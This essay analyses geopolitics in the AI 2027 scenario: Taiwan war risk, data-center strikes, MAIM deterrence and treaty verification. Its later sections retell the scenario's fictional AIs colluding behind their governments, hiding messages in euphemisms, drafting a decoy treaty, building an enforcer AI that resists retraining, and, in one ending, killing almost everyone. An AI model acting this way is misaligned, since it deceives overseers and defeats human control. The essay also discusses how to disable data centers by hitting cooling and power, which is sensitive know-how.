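An attack in mid-2026, when Party members first discuss it, would have done far more damage than a later one. The earlier attack would have cut US compute by about half by the end of 2027, and OpenBrain might not have been able to run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers on schedule. But in mid-2026 the General Secretary has only just agreed to take AI seriously, and few leaders would start a war over a technology they had ignored until that year. By the time the leadership believes that AI will decide the balance of power, an attack would work too slowly to affect the result. I think this is the best available explanation for China's restraint in the second half of 2027, although no character in the scenario gives it.

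The cutoff would matter even more in 2028, when both countries build robots and weapons in large numbers. In the race ending, the two countries' special economic zones are producing a million robots a month by the end of that year, and the robots need their own chips as well as large AIs in data centers to direct them. A shortage of 40 percent or more after a year would slow the American buildup. China also has a larger industrial base, so it would do better in a contest over factories and robots than in one over research. On the other hand, superintelligent AIs might find ways to build new chip factories quickly. AI 2027 barely covers this possibility, and describes very rapid growth in robotics in 2028 but much less change in how chips are made.

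In the slowdown ending, the treaty depends on chip factories making replacement chips for both countries within several months. If a war had destroyed TSMC's factories the year before, replacing the chips would have taken much longer, giving each side more time to cheat. By not attacking Taiwan, China also preserves factories later needed for the treaty.

### Is the missing war a flaw?

A war over Taiwan could start for reasons other than AI. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told his armed forces to be ready to invade successfully by 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army. Burns added that this didn't mean Xi had decided to invade. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's military also found that Beijing expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. In AI 2027, that deadline falls in the months when China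 is most desperate about AI.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war over Taiwan might come before advanced AI. China is building barges for landing heavy equipment, practicing landings with civilian ferries, and holding more frequent exercises around the island that could quickly turn into a blockade. Chinese leaders may also think that their position will worsen as growth slows and the population ages. When the post appeared, Manifold, a prediction market, gave a 22 percent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. The blogger thought the 22 percent figure was a little high and had bet against it. The markets apparently don't count blockades, so the chance of some serious conflict is higher than these figures.

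Even at 37 percent, an invasion before 2030 is less likely than not, so these numbers don't show that the team picked the wrong main storyline. But they apply to a world in which most people, including most officials, don't expect superintelligence within months. In AI 2027 the Chinese leadership does expect it and fears for its survival, so the chance of war should be higher than the market's estimate. The blogger argues only that forecasters who leave out such shocks should say so and estimate how likely they are. According to the blogger, even the AI Futures Project's later all-things-considered forecasts don't mention the possibility of a conflict.

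The omission is more serious if AI progress is slower. If superintelligence arrives around 2030, a war that starts in 2027 could reduce the supply of compute for several years before the decisive period. By the same calculation as before, two years without Taiwanese chips would leave the United States with 60 percent less compute than it would otherwise have had. War would also probably delay AI progress overall, since both countries would lose chips. It is much less clear that war would help China relative to the United States. Washington would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and the blogger thinks the United States might keep a good part of its advantage.

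Readers asked the AI Futures Project this question soon after the scenario came out. One thought that China was extremely likely to invade if it feared that the United States would reach superintelligence first. Another argued that a Chinese leader who believed the scenario should blockade Taiwan right away, because nothing else would even out the two countries' access to chips in time. The second argument has merit, because cutting off Taiwan's chips works only if it starts well before the intelligence explosion, and a published forecast gives Beijing the warning that the fictional leadership lacks.

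### What holds Beijing back

The latest annual threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, from March 2026, supports the scenario's peaceful course. The agencies judged that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. Beijing has also been purging its military leadership. In January 2026 it announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, its most senior general, after removing several others. The purge probably makes a large amphibious operation harder in the short run, although some observers suspect that Xi is removing officers who doubted his 2027 goal.

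This is good evidence about ordinary times but much weaker evidence about the crisis in the scenario. The agencies were assessing leaders who, as far as outsiders can tell, don't believe that a small American lead in AI will soon leave China defenseless. If China's leaders came to believe that, they could change their plans within weeks, especially if their army had already prepared for another reason.

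TSMC's expansion in the United States is reducing the value of an attack only slowly. Its first factory in Arizona began volume production in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer made there for Blackwell, Nvidia's leading line of AI chips at the time. But TSMC still introduces its newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan, and the wafers from Arizona have mostly had to go there for the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. If Arizona made a fifth of TSMC's American AI chips and American plants could package them, the loss after a year would drop from 40 percent to 32. So the United States would remain very exposed in 2027, and the scenario's figure of more than 80 percent is reasonable.

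War would badly damage China's economy. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's output by almost 17 percent in the first year, compared with about 7 percent for the United States. China might also lose the war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, ran a war game of a 2026 invasion two dozen times, and the landing failed in most runs. China lost much of its navy, and the defenders also suffered heavy losses, including American aircraft carriers.

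In peacetime, consequences like these are probably enough to deter Beijing. I'm less sure they would deter the General Secretary in November 2027, because he believes the alternative may be the end of Communist Party rule. A leader in that position would accept a deep recession and even a serious risk of defeat if the attack could save him. He should still hold back, because an invasion wouldn't close the gap in time.

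A blockade is harder to rule out than an invasion, because China could use it to bargain instead of trying to win the compute race. It could stop chip shipments, or take one of Taiwan's small outlying islands, and offer to back down in exchange for looser export controls or the mutual slowdown it wants. Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost China about 9 percent of output in the first year, roughly half the cost of a war. The American boom of late 2027 depends on AI and on a stock market full of AI companies, so even a short interruption in chip supply would hurt the President. Yet in the race ending, when he rejects the concessions China offers, China doesn't threaten that supply. I find that harder to believe than its decision not to invade. A blockade could still escalate into a war, possibly a nuclear one, but Beijing would have had much more reason to try it than an invasion.

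## Why are strikes on data centers planned but never ordered?

The United States has a military option too. In *AI 2027*, the White House prepares in August 2027 for the possibility that China threatens the American lead. Its main plan is to give OpenBrain the data centers of its competitors. As a last resort, it also asks the Pentagon for "a plan for kinetic attacks on Chinese datacenters", meaning attacks with bombs, missiles or drones rather than cyberattacks. *AI 2027* gives no details of the plan, and no President in the story uses it.

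Strikes come up again in October, when OpenBrain's Oversight Committee is deciding what to do about Agent-4. Researchers and executives who want to keep using the model argue that slowing down would cost the United States its lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take kinetic strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options "extreme and unlikely".

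They leave out the government's main plan, the transfer of data centers, which restores the American lead in the slowdown ending without any missiles.

In Beijing's own debate that August, the doves want a second theft and the hawks want action against Taiwan, but nobody suggests attacking American data centers. Scott Alexander considers that possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, where he speaks for himself and not for the team. He writes that if everyone can see that America will reach superintelligence three months before China, China may have to choose between giving up and doing something dramatic, and he gives strikes on American data centers as a possible example. The country about to lose has more to gain from such a strike than the country in front, so China has the stronger motive in AI 2027, even though it is the Pentagon that has a plan.

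### What a strike on the CDZ would destroy

The CDZ is an unusually good target. In August 2027 it holds the equivalent of 5 million H100s, or 60 percent of China's compute, and draws 4 gigawatts of power. If an attack destroyed all of it, China would have 4 percent of the world's AI compute instead of 10, and the American advantage would grow from 7:1 to 17.5:1. DeepCent uses 75 percent of Chinese compute, so it would lose four-fifths of its chips.

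A real attack would probably destroy less, because 5 million chips fill many buildings. But an attacker can stop the chips without destroying them. The chips overheat within minutes if the cooling fails, so damage to substations, transformers or cooling equipment would shut down much of the site. China makes more large transformers than any other country and could perhaps repair the damage in months.

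Replacing the chips destroyed in a strike would take longer than replacing the buildings. In the scenario, China's stock grows by roughly 550,000 H100 equivalents a month, from 5 million in February 2027 to about 8.3 million in August. At that rate, China would need nine months to replace 5 million. If war also cut off smuggled and legal imports, about 47 percent of its supply, it would need about 17 months. Replacing the buildings might not add much time, because existing ones can be converted quickly. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first Colossus data center inside an old factory in Memphis in 122 days.

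In the race ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence four months after August. A successful strike on China's Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) would therefore take China out of the race, while a Chinese attack on Taiwan would delay the United States only slightly.

The stolen model would almost certainly survive a strike. In the scenario, Agent-2's weights take up about 2.5 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive, and the companies in the DeepCent collective have been sharing weights between data centers since late 2026. DeepCent could still run the model. OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 on roughly a million H100 equivalents, so DeepCent's remaining 1.25 million could run about 300,000 copies of a model that size. That would leave no compute for experiments, which are the bottleneck in research at this stage. The government could give DeepCent the rest of China's chips, but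 many of them are in small clusters or run other parts of the economy.

An attack would also kill people, since the plan for the CDZ houses China's best AI researchers next to the machines they work on. Killing them would slow China less than it would have a few years earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that OpenBrain's research in June 2027 would run at half speed without any humans. A slowdown that large would be severe, but destroying its chips would set DeepCent back more.

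### The reactors next door

Tianwan is on the coast of the Yellow Sea, so American ships and submarines could reach it with cruise missiles, but its reactors make an attack much harder to justify. Article 56 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits attacks on nuclear power stations, and on military targets near them, if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The protection ends only in narrow cases, such as when a nearby target gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Under the protocol, governments should also avoid putting military targets near nuclear plants.

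China has joined the protocol. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* rejects the special rule for nuclear plants. An American commander would apply the ordinary tests of whether the CDZ is a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If the Chinese military uses DeepCent's models, the CDZ is probably a military objective. Whether the harm to civilians would be excessive depends on the reactors.

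Modern missiles could hit the data center without hitting a reactor building. The greater danger is that the attack cuts the plant off from the grid, because a reactor needs electricity for cooling even after it shuts down. The Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, which Russia occupied in 2022, had lost all outside power ten times by the autumn of 2025, once for about a month, and its diesel generators prevented an accident each time. But its reactors had long been shut down and gave off much less heat than Tianwan's would. Attacking the site's power supply would be the easiest way for the United States to stop the chips, but it would also be one of the most dangerous for the reactors.

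Washington would also have trouble justifying the war itself. The United Nations Charter allows force in self-defense against an armed attack, and a rival's research program isn't one, even when it runs on a stolen model. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. Legal objections probably wouldn't stop a President who thought he was about to lose control of the world, but they would make it harder to keep allies on his side.

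### Why American data centers are harder to destroy

OpenBrain's computers are on campuses across the United States, joined by fiber-optic cables so fast that they work almost as one machine. In March 2027, OpenBrain has at least five data centers. Three large ones run copies of Agent-2 to produce training data, and two more update the weights.

| August 2027 | The CDZ | OpenBrain's campuses |
|---|---|---|
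| Compute, in H100 equivalents | 5 million | About 16.7 million |
| Share of national compute | 60% | 29% |
| Number of sites | 1 | At least 5 |
| National compute left if all of it were destroyed | 40% | 71% |

China couldn't win by destroying only OpenBrain's campuses. If China wiped out OpenBrain's 20 percent of the world's AI compute and the President then gave OpenBrain its competitors' 30 percent, OpenBrain would have 1.5 times the compute it had before the attack. Moving its work would take time, which might matter with DeepCent only two months behind. But to stop the American project for good, China would have to hit most of the large data centers in the United States.

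The Pentagon can attack a coastal site in China from the sea, but China has few conventional weapons that can reach data centers in the American interior. AI 2027 describes one way around this in a footnote on the weapons that Agent-5 offers the American military in 2028. Spies could smuggle in large numbers of small drones and launch them at data centers and military bases from a few kilometers away.

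Ukraine carried out a similar attack on June 1, 2025, two months after the scenario came out. Its security service launched 117 drones from trucks near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from the front, and destroyed or damaged a number of strategic bombers. China would therefore not need superintelligent AI to design weapons that could threaten American data centers. Small drones carry only a few kilograms of explosive, but the transformers and cooling equipment outside a data center are easier to damage than the chips inside.

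Iran has already attacked commercial data centers. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. The strikes disrupted cloud services in the region, including some that banks used, and Amazon advised customers to move their work elsewhere.

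Iran's strikes are good evidence that cheap weapons can disable a modern data center and that the damage spreads through power and water systems. They are weaker evidence of how a great power would respond to an attack on its main AI project, because Iran hit regional cloud facilities in countries that had not started the war, and it was already under heavy attack at the time.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

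In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published a month before AI 2027, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known theory of strikes on data centers. They argue that great powers will sabotage any rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and that none will make such a bid because all of them expect to be sabotaged. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

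MAIM is a ladder of increasingly hostile steps. A state starts by spying on its rival's AI projects. It can then sabotage them covertly, for example by having an insider spoil a training run, and after that openly launch cyberattacks on them, including on their power or cooling. Physical attacks on data centers come near the top, but Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower steps will probably be enough.

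The theory requires that states can see roughly how far their rivals have got, that the projects are vulnerable, that the threat to attack is believable, and that rivals have some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to support these conditions, including building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means, and inspecting each other's sites. The CDZ goes badly against the advice on location because it sits beside a nuclear plant in a densely populated province and its researchers live on site.

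Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja revised the argument somewhat in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), giving the nuclear comparison less weight. They explain that mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM with American efforts to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

Iran is a useful test case because its rivals took many of these steps against its nuclear program. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. In June 2025 American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites. The sabotage delayed Iran but didn't persuade it to give up enrichment, and the conflict had grown into a wider war by 2026. Unlike China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

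### What the critics say

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at RAND, make the most damaging criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project in response to a threat as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

Some simple algebra makes their objection clearer. Suppose a state gains *W* if it races and wins, but its rival stops the project with probability *q*. If that happens, the state suffers harm *K* beyond the loss of the project. Racing is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qK*, and stopping voluntarily is worth zero. If *K* is zero, racing is better for any *q* below 1. If *q* is 0.8, the threat deters only when *K* is more than a quarter of *W*. Deterrence therefore depends on whatever extra harm comes with the sabotage, such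 as a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help even when it doesn't stop a determined state. The state has to spend money and effort on protecting its project, which leaves less for research. If rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, the state has a reason to choose safer ones. And a state that ignores repeated warnings shows how aggressive it is, so its rivals can justify stronger measures. The first two benefits are real but small compared with control of the world. The third answers the RAND objection only if the stronger measures are very costly to the racing state, which brings back the risk of war that MAIM was supposed to reduce.

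Critics have also challenged each condition MAIM needs. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that progress toward superintelligence is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Satellites can count buildings and measure waste heat, but they can't detect a better algorithm. The RAND researchers worry that bad intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right, but a state still can't know when to carry out its threat if it can't see its rival's progress.

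Another critic, David Abecassis, says that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond after it crossed a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think most projections have this taking months to years. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

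Another objection, from *Against racing to AGI* (2025), is that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if projects were very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because it would then rest on the threat of ballistic missile attack alone. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects for much the same reason. But a company that leaves its project open to sabotage by foreign governments also leaves it open to theft, as the theft of Agent-2 shows.

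*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, argues more generally that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The algebra above supports this when the extra loss from being sabotaged is low. The result changes if that loss is high enough, so the algebra doesn't support the post's claim that the concept is demonstrably false. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a newsletter article, starts from the fear behind all these arguments, that a great power expecting to be dominated might start a preventive war.

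### MAIM in the story

Kokotajlo and colleagues cite *Superintelligence Strategy* in a footnote to the December 2027 section of the slowdown ending, when China is considering war. They write that the dynamics of nuclear deterrence apply "to some extent" to AGI. Yet the rivalry they describe meets few of the conditions for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

Progress is hard to see from outside because OpenBrain keeps its best models inside the company. China loses its last spy there in August, just before Agent-4 starts making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. For the next two months, China can probably see the data centers but not what the AI in them can do. A whistleblower then tells the *New York Times* about Agent-4, which gives China some of the missing information. In the race ending, the General Secretary understands the danger well enough by November to offer large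 concessions.

In the scenario, AI becomes better than any human at AI research in August 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. Those four months are enough time to order a strike that the military has already planned, but very little time for the two governments to agree on what counts as a red line, which neither tries to do.

The two countries are vulnerable in different ways, though both harden their projects against hackers. American cyberattacks still slow China considerably in the slowdown ending, so missiles aren't the only threat left, but the two countries have moved a long way toward the situation that *Against racing to AGI* describes. China puts most of its chips in a single isolated site, which helps protect them from hackers but makes them an easier target for missiles. Beijing may not take the danger of an attack seriously, or it may trust its nuclear weapons to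 prevent one.

The Pentagon's plan can't correct that impression or deter China, because it is secret and Beijing apparently doesn't know about it. The closest thing to MAIM in the story comes in February 2028, when China makes vague threats of war to stop the United States from racing ahead. The President decides that China probably won't carry them out and races ahead anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja predict that a secretive, heavily hardened race to superintelligence would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. In AI 2027, the United States and China run such a race, but neither goes beyond cyberattacks on the other's project. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not settle which forecast is better, because no government has yet believed that a rival was months from superintelligence.

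### Why the President never gives the order

A strike makes sense for a government if *p* × *s* × *L* exceeds *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the rival will otherwise win a decisive advantage, *s* is the share of that risk the strike would remove, *L* is what the government would lose if the rival won, and *C* is the expected harm from the war that might follow, including a nuclear one. The numbers below are invented, but they fit the situations in the story.

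In August 2027 DeepCent is moving at less than half OpenBrain's pace, so the chance of a Chinese victory is low, perhaps 5 percent. An American strike might remove 80 percent of that danger, a gain of 4 percent of *L*, but a war with a nuclear power would very likely do more harm than that. In November of the race ending, the danger to China is much greater, perhaps 70 percent, but an attack on widely scattered American data centers might remove only a tenth of it, a gain of 7 percent of *L*. Neither government has a good reason to strike, because the United States is in little danger of losing the race and China can't do enough damage to American data centers.

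The slowdown ending is more dangerous by December 2027, when OpenBrain has used up its lead replacing Agent-4 and the two countries' models are about equally capable. If the President hadn't already acted, he might have put the danger at 50 percent, and the product would be 40 percent of *L*. The White House ordered the plan for this situation, and the CDZ is still the best target in the world. But in November the President had already given OpenBrain its competitors' data centers, which left it with five times DeepCent's compute and restored its lead without a war.

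That option depends on a lot of luck at home. The leaders of five rival companies agree to give up their projects for token payments, and none of them sues. If one had sued, or if the transfer had taken six months, the President would have faced a Chinese project as advanced as his own and a Pentagon plan to destroy most of it.

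## How is the treaty reached in the slowdown ending, and could it hold?

Neither government orders a strike, so only an agreement can stop the race before one side wins it. In August 2027, American diplomats sketch an AI arms control treaty. They wonder whether the two countries could avoid nuclear war if AI undermined deterrence, and whether both could halt research if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue. They have some hope because large data centers are hard to hide and the nuclear treaties offer a model. But the US government would rather extend its lead, and Chinese officials' overtures on arms control lead nowhere. After a whistleblower exposes Agent-4 in October, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in, but no treaty results.

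In the race ending, China asks again in November. The General Secretary, who now fears both regime change and misaligned AI, offers "unprecedented concessions" for a treaty pausing AI development. *AI 2027* doesn't list the concessions. Most Americans favor negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" A pause would have kept the American lead at three months and given OpenBrain time to find out whom Agent-5 serves. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of keeping control, so the President turns down the offer when there is almost no time left for another.

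The talks of December 2027 get further in the slowdown ending. China wants a mutual slowdown before OpenBrain's fivefold advantage in compute takes effect. Short of war, the diplomats consider pausing AI development, merging both countries' research into one international project, or creating a regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Engineers on both sides think they could enforce such an agreement, but neither government trusts the engineers' guesses enough to make a deal, and neither wants to appear to give in. Washington then tightens its export controls and requires all chips to carry tamper-resistant hardware that, among other things, tracks their location.

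### The deal of July 2028

By June 2028 both countries have superhuman AIs, which do most of the negotiating. At a summit that month, Safer-4 advises some of the Americans through earpieces, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on custom laptops. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese refuse because they suspect a trick, which is reasonable, since a rival would say the same thing to get hold of the model or to make China stop using it. The Americans then propose tests that China can run in its own data centers. China has older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The talks stall when the Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centers.

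DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 in July without telling its government. A footnote in *AI 2027* suggests that it might hide the message in its public writing, as euphemisms that Safer-4 can decode. If Beijing found out, the Americans' only proof would be Safer-4's interpretation. DeepCent-2 admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants power, compute and interesting research problems forever, regards the Chinese population as an obstacle, and asks what Safer-4 will offer in return for its help.

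The two AIs divide the future according to their strength. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. The scenario gives no percentages, but invented ones can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose Safer-4's side would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose a tenth of the total value by fighting. War is then worth 70 percent to Safer-4 and 10 percent to DeepCent-2, so any division that gives Safer-4 between 70 and 90 percent is better for both than a war.

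Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 also trade, because they want different things. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do nearly anything there. If Safer-4 wants to overthrow the Chinese government and install an American puppet state, DeepCent-2 will accept that for an extra few percent of the resources.

Neither AI trusts the other, so they need a way to enforce the bargain. They first write a decoy treaty for the public, which appears to give both countries almost everything they want. Then they agree to design a new AI together, Consensus-1, whose highest priority is to enforce the treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it. Officially it will enforce the decoy, but it will also enforce the secret bargain. The AIs plan new hardware that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries will replace their old chips with this hardware under international monitoring.

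*AI 2027* doesn't describe how Consensus-1 would police the division of space. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, another story with a Consensus-1, gives one version. In that story, Consensus-1 limits one AI to 25 percent of the resources and the other to 50 percent, leaves the rest for people to distribute, and uses a robotic police force against violators.

DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 gives the White House an accurate account of the whole conversation. Both governments accept the treaty because the speed of progress frightens people, the public in both countries wants a deal, and the AIs make a convincing case that the treaty is verifiable. In August 2028 the chip factories begin converting. Each country upgrades its data centers in small steps so that both will finish at about the same time. They can replace the most important chips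 first, so either country would lose a lot by backing out, even early on. By October the new chips are a significant minority of the total.

### How the two deals end

Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. The AIs on both sides had planned this for years. Other conflicts then die down or end in America's favor, and countries join a federal world government called the United Nations but plainly under American control.

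The race ending also has a deal, and its public version is similar to the slowdown treaty. In 2028 Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 secretly agree to support each other against humans. They then persuade their own militaries that the other side is building terrifying weapons, so both countries give them more factories and control. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which Consensus-1 will replace them both, and they promise that it will want America and China to flourish.

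| | Race ending, 2029 | Slowdown ending, July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| American negotiator | Agent-5, which serves Agent-4 | Safer-4, loyal to the Oversight Committee |
| Chinese negotiator | DeepCent-2, misaligned | DeepCent-2, misaligned |
| Governments that know the real terms | Neither | The United States |
| What Consensus-1 enforces | A compromise between two misaligned AIs | The bargain between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 |
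| Result | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in mid-2030 | Communist rule ends around 2030, and the United States leads a world government |

The difference between the treaties in the two endings depends almost entirely on whether OpenBrain has solved alignment. The diplomacy, monitoring and chip replacement are much the same in both, and a citizen reading the news in 2028 or 2029 couldn't tell which treaty had been signed. AI 2027 warns that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, so the better treaty depends on the part of the scenario that its creators trust least.

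### Could the treaty hold?

In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that an AI designed by both sides removes the need for trust. Once people can align a superintelligence with its makers' instructions, they can also align one with a treaty. If one side backed out when 30 percent of its chips were new ones bound to the treaty, it would have to fight those chips and all of its opponent's infrastructure at the same time. Hidden data centers would also matter less, because each country's own treaty-bound AI would find them.

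That argument requires both governments to be able to align a superintelligence, and neither ending meets that condition. In the race ending, Agent-4 has learned to align its successor with itself, but people haven't learned to align either system. In the slowdown ending, only the Americans can align a superintelligence. China's experts would have to judge whether Consensus-1 is loyal to the treaty, and DeepCent-2 is the only system that could help them.

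The 30 percent example also works badly when one side is much stronger. Suppose strength in a conflict depends on compute, OpenBrain still has five times as much compute as DeepCent, and both sides replace their chips at the same rate. The table shows the number of chips on each side of the fight if one country cheats, in units of DeepCent's total.

| Share of chips replaced | The US cheats: for it | The US cheats: against it | China cheats: for it | China cheats: against it |
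|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 67% | 1.7 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 5.7 |

China could never gain by cheating, but the United States could until both sides had replaced about 40 percent of their chips, so the treaty protects China only after that point.

Reaching 40 percent would also take about six months of the factories' whole output if the stock of chips doubles every year, because they would then make as much compute in the next twelve months as exists today. Replacing two-thirds would take almost nine months, and replacing everything would take a year. If replacement began in August 2028, China would be exposed until early 2029. By October the share replaced would be between 12 and 19 percent, which fits the scenario's "significant minority". The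 scenario's estimate of several months for replacing everything looks too short, unless superintelligent managers can greatly speed up the factories.

Replacing the most important chips first would shorten the dangerous period. The United States also has little reason to cheat, because the secret bargain already gives it more than it could safely take by force. China doesn't know about the bargain, so a careful Chinese general looking at the numbers should have objected to the schedule, though DeepCent-2 presumably reassured him.

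A leak is the greater danger. The Oversight Committee has ten to twenty members, and they, their staff and their AI assistants can all read the logs of conversations with Safer-4. Unless the committee restricts access, dozens of people could learn during an election campaign that the treaty is a decoy. A year earlier, somebody at OpenBrain gave a memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. If the same thing happened in the autumn of 2028, Beijing would learn that its AI had betrayed it while most of its chips were still the old kind. It might not believe the story, since it dismissed a similar warning in June and DeepCent-2 would surely call the leak American disinformation. If it did believe it, there would be a new cause for the war that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

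The two governments couldn't rely on lie detectors to find out the truth, according to a footnote in AI 2027. China wouldn't trust detectors built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 could rig Chinese ones to show that the Americans were lying.

### Is it a settlement between states?

Under ordinary treaty law, China could probably get out of this treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) lets a state withdraw its consent if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud (Article 49) or corrupted its representative (Article 50). Safer-4 offers China's negotiator a share of space and discusses paying more for permission to overthrow the government, while the White House receives an accurate report. Lawyers would have to decide whether an AI can be a representative, since the drafters had people in mind, but the facts are close to a textbook case. China is a party to the convention,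 and the United States signed it without ratifying it. In the story, none of this would help China, because the chips it would need to resist the treaty are the ones that enforce it.

The deal also doesn't resolve what the two governments were fighting about. China wanted a slowdown because it feared that a more advanced America would bring down the Communist Party, and the treaty leads to that outcome. If Chinese leaders had known the terms, they would have had no reason to sign and a strong reason to attack before the new chips were in place. The United States gets China's signature by bribing its AI adviser, so the slowdown ending doesn't show how a rising superpower could reassure a rival that it won't use its future strength, which is the commitment problem.

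The treaty still has some value for ordinary people in both countries, since they avoid a war and most of them become rich. It arguably resembles a surrender on generous terms, except that the losing government doesn't know it has surrendered. In both endings, the two governments never reach an agreement whose terms they both understand. Their last serious chance to do so is in December 2027, when the negotiators are still human. Those talks fail mainly for political reasons, but also because of doubts about verification.

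### How well could the two sides check a simpler treaty?

An appendix to the scenario lists four ways to check compliance with an AI agreement:

| Method | What each side would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | Look for large training runs with spies, hackers and satellites | A well-guarded hidden server could escape detection |
| Compute moratorium | Let inspectors confirm that the chips are off | Very expensive, and small hidden clusters matter more over time |
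| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Register all advanced chips and let the other side monitor what they compute | Someone could tamper with the devices |
| AI lie detection | Ask officials whether their government is cheating | Current detectors work badly, and politicians don't want them |

The appendix treats a moratorium as the most reliable method. If one side hid 5 percent of its compute, it could do research about 5 percent as fast as before, which would be tolerable for a while. That reasoning gets weaker as AI improves. By February 2028 Safer-3 has a multiplier of 200, and 5 percent of that is 10, the multiplier OpenBrain had in June 2027. A cheater with a copy of such a model and a twentieth of the chips could make about ten months of algorithmic progress every month while everyone else's research was paused. Hardware monitoring avoids this problem because the large, legal data centers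 keep running and the hidden ones can't catch up.

Some of this hardware is close to existing. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signed message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server. This can tell a data center in Singapore from one in Shanghai, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that could estimate the location of its chips, and that customers could choose whether to install it.

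The harder task is to check what a chip computes without exposing its owner's secrets. The scenario's engineers favor something like FlexHEG, a 2025 design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. It puts the chip in a secure enclosure with a second processor, which checks that the chip's work follows agreed rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. It concludes that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI with these checks, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attackers. The scenario's diplomats are in a similar position in December 2027, except that their engineers have AIs to help them.

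China would also have to trust the hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The scenario addresses this distrust by having each side help design the devices, supervise their installation and send regular inspectors. But in December 2027 the United States imposes the devices unilaterally. Beijing would see them as a tool of American export policy, which could make the same technology harder to use for a treaty later.

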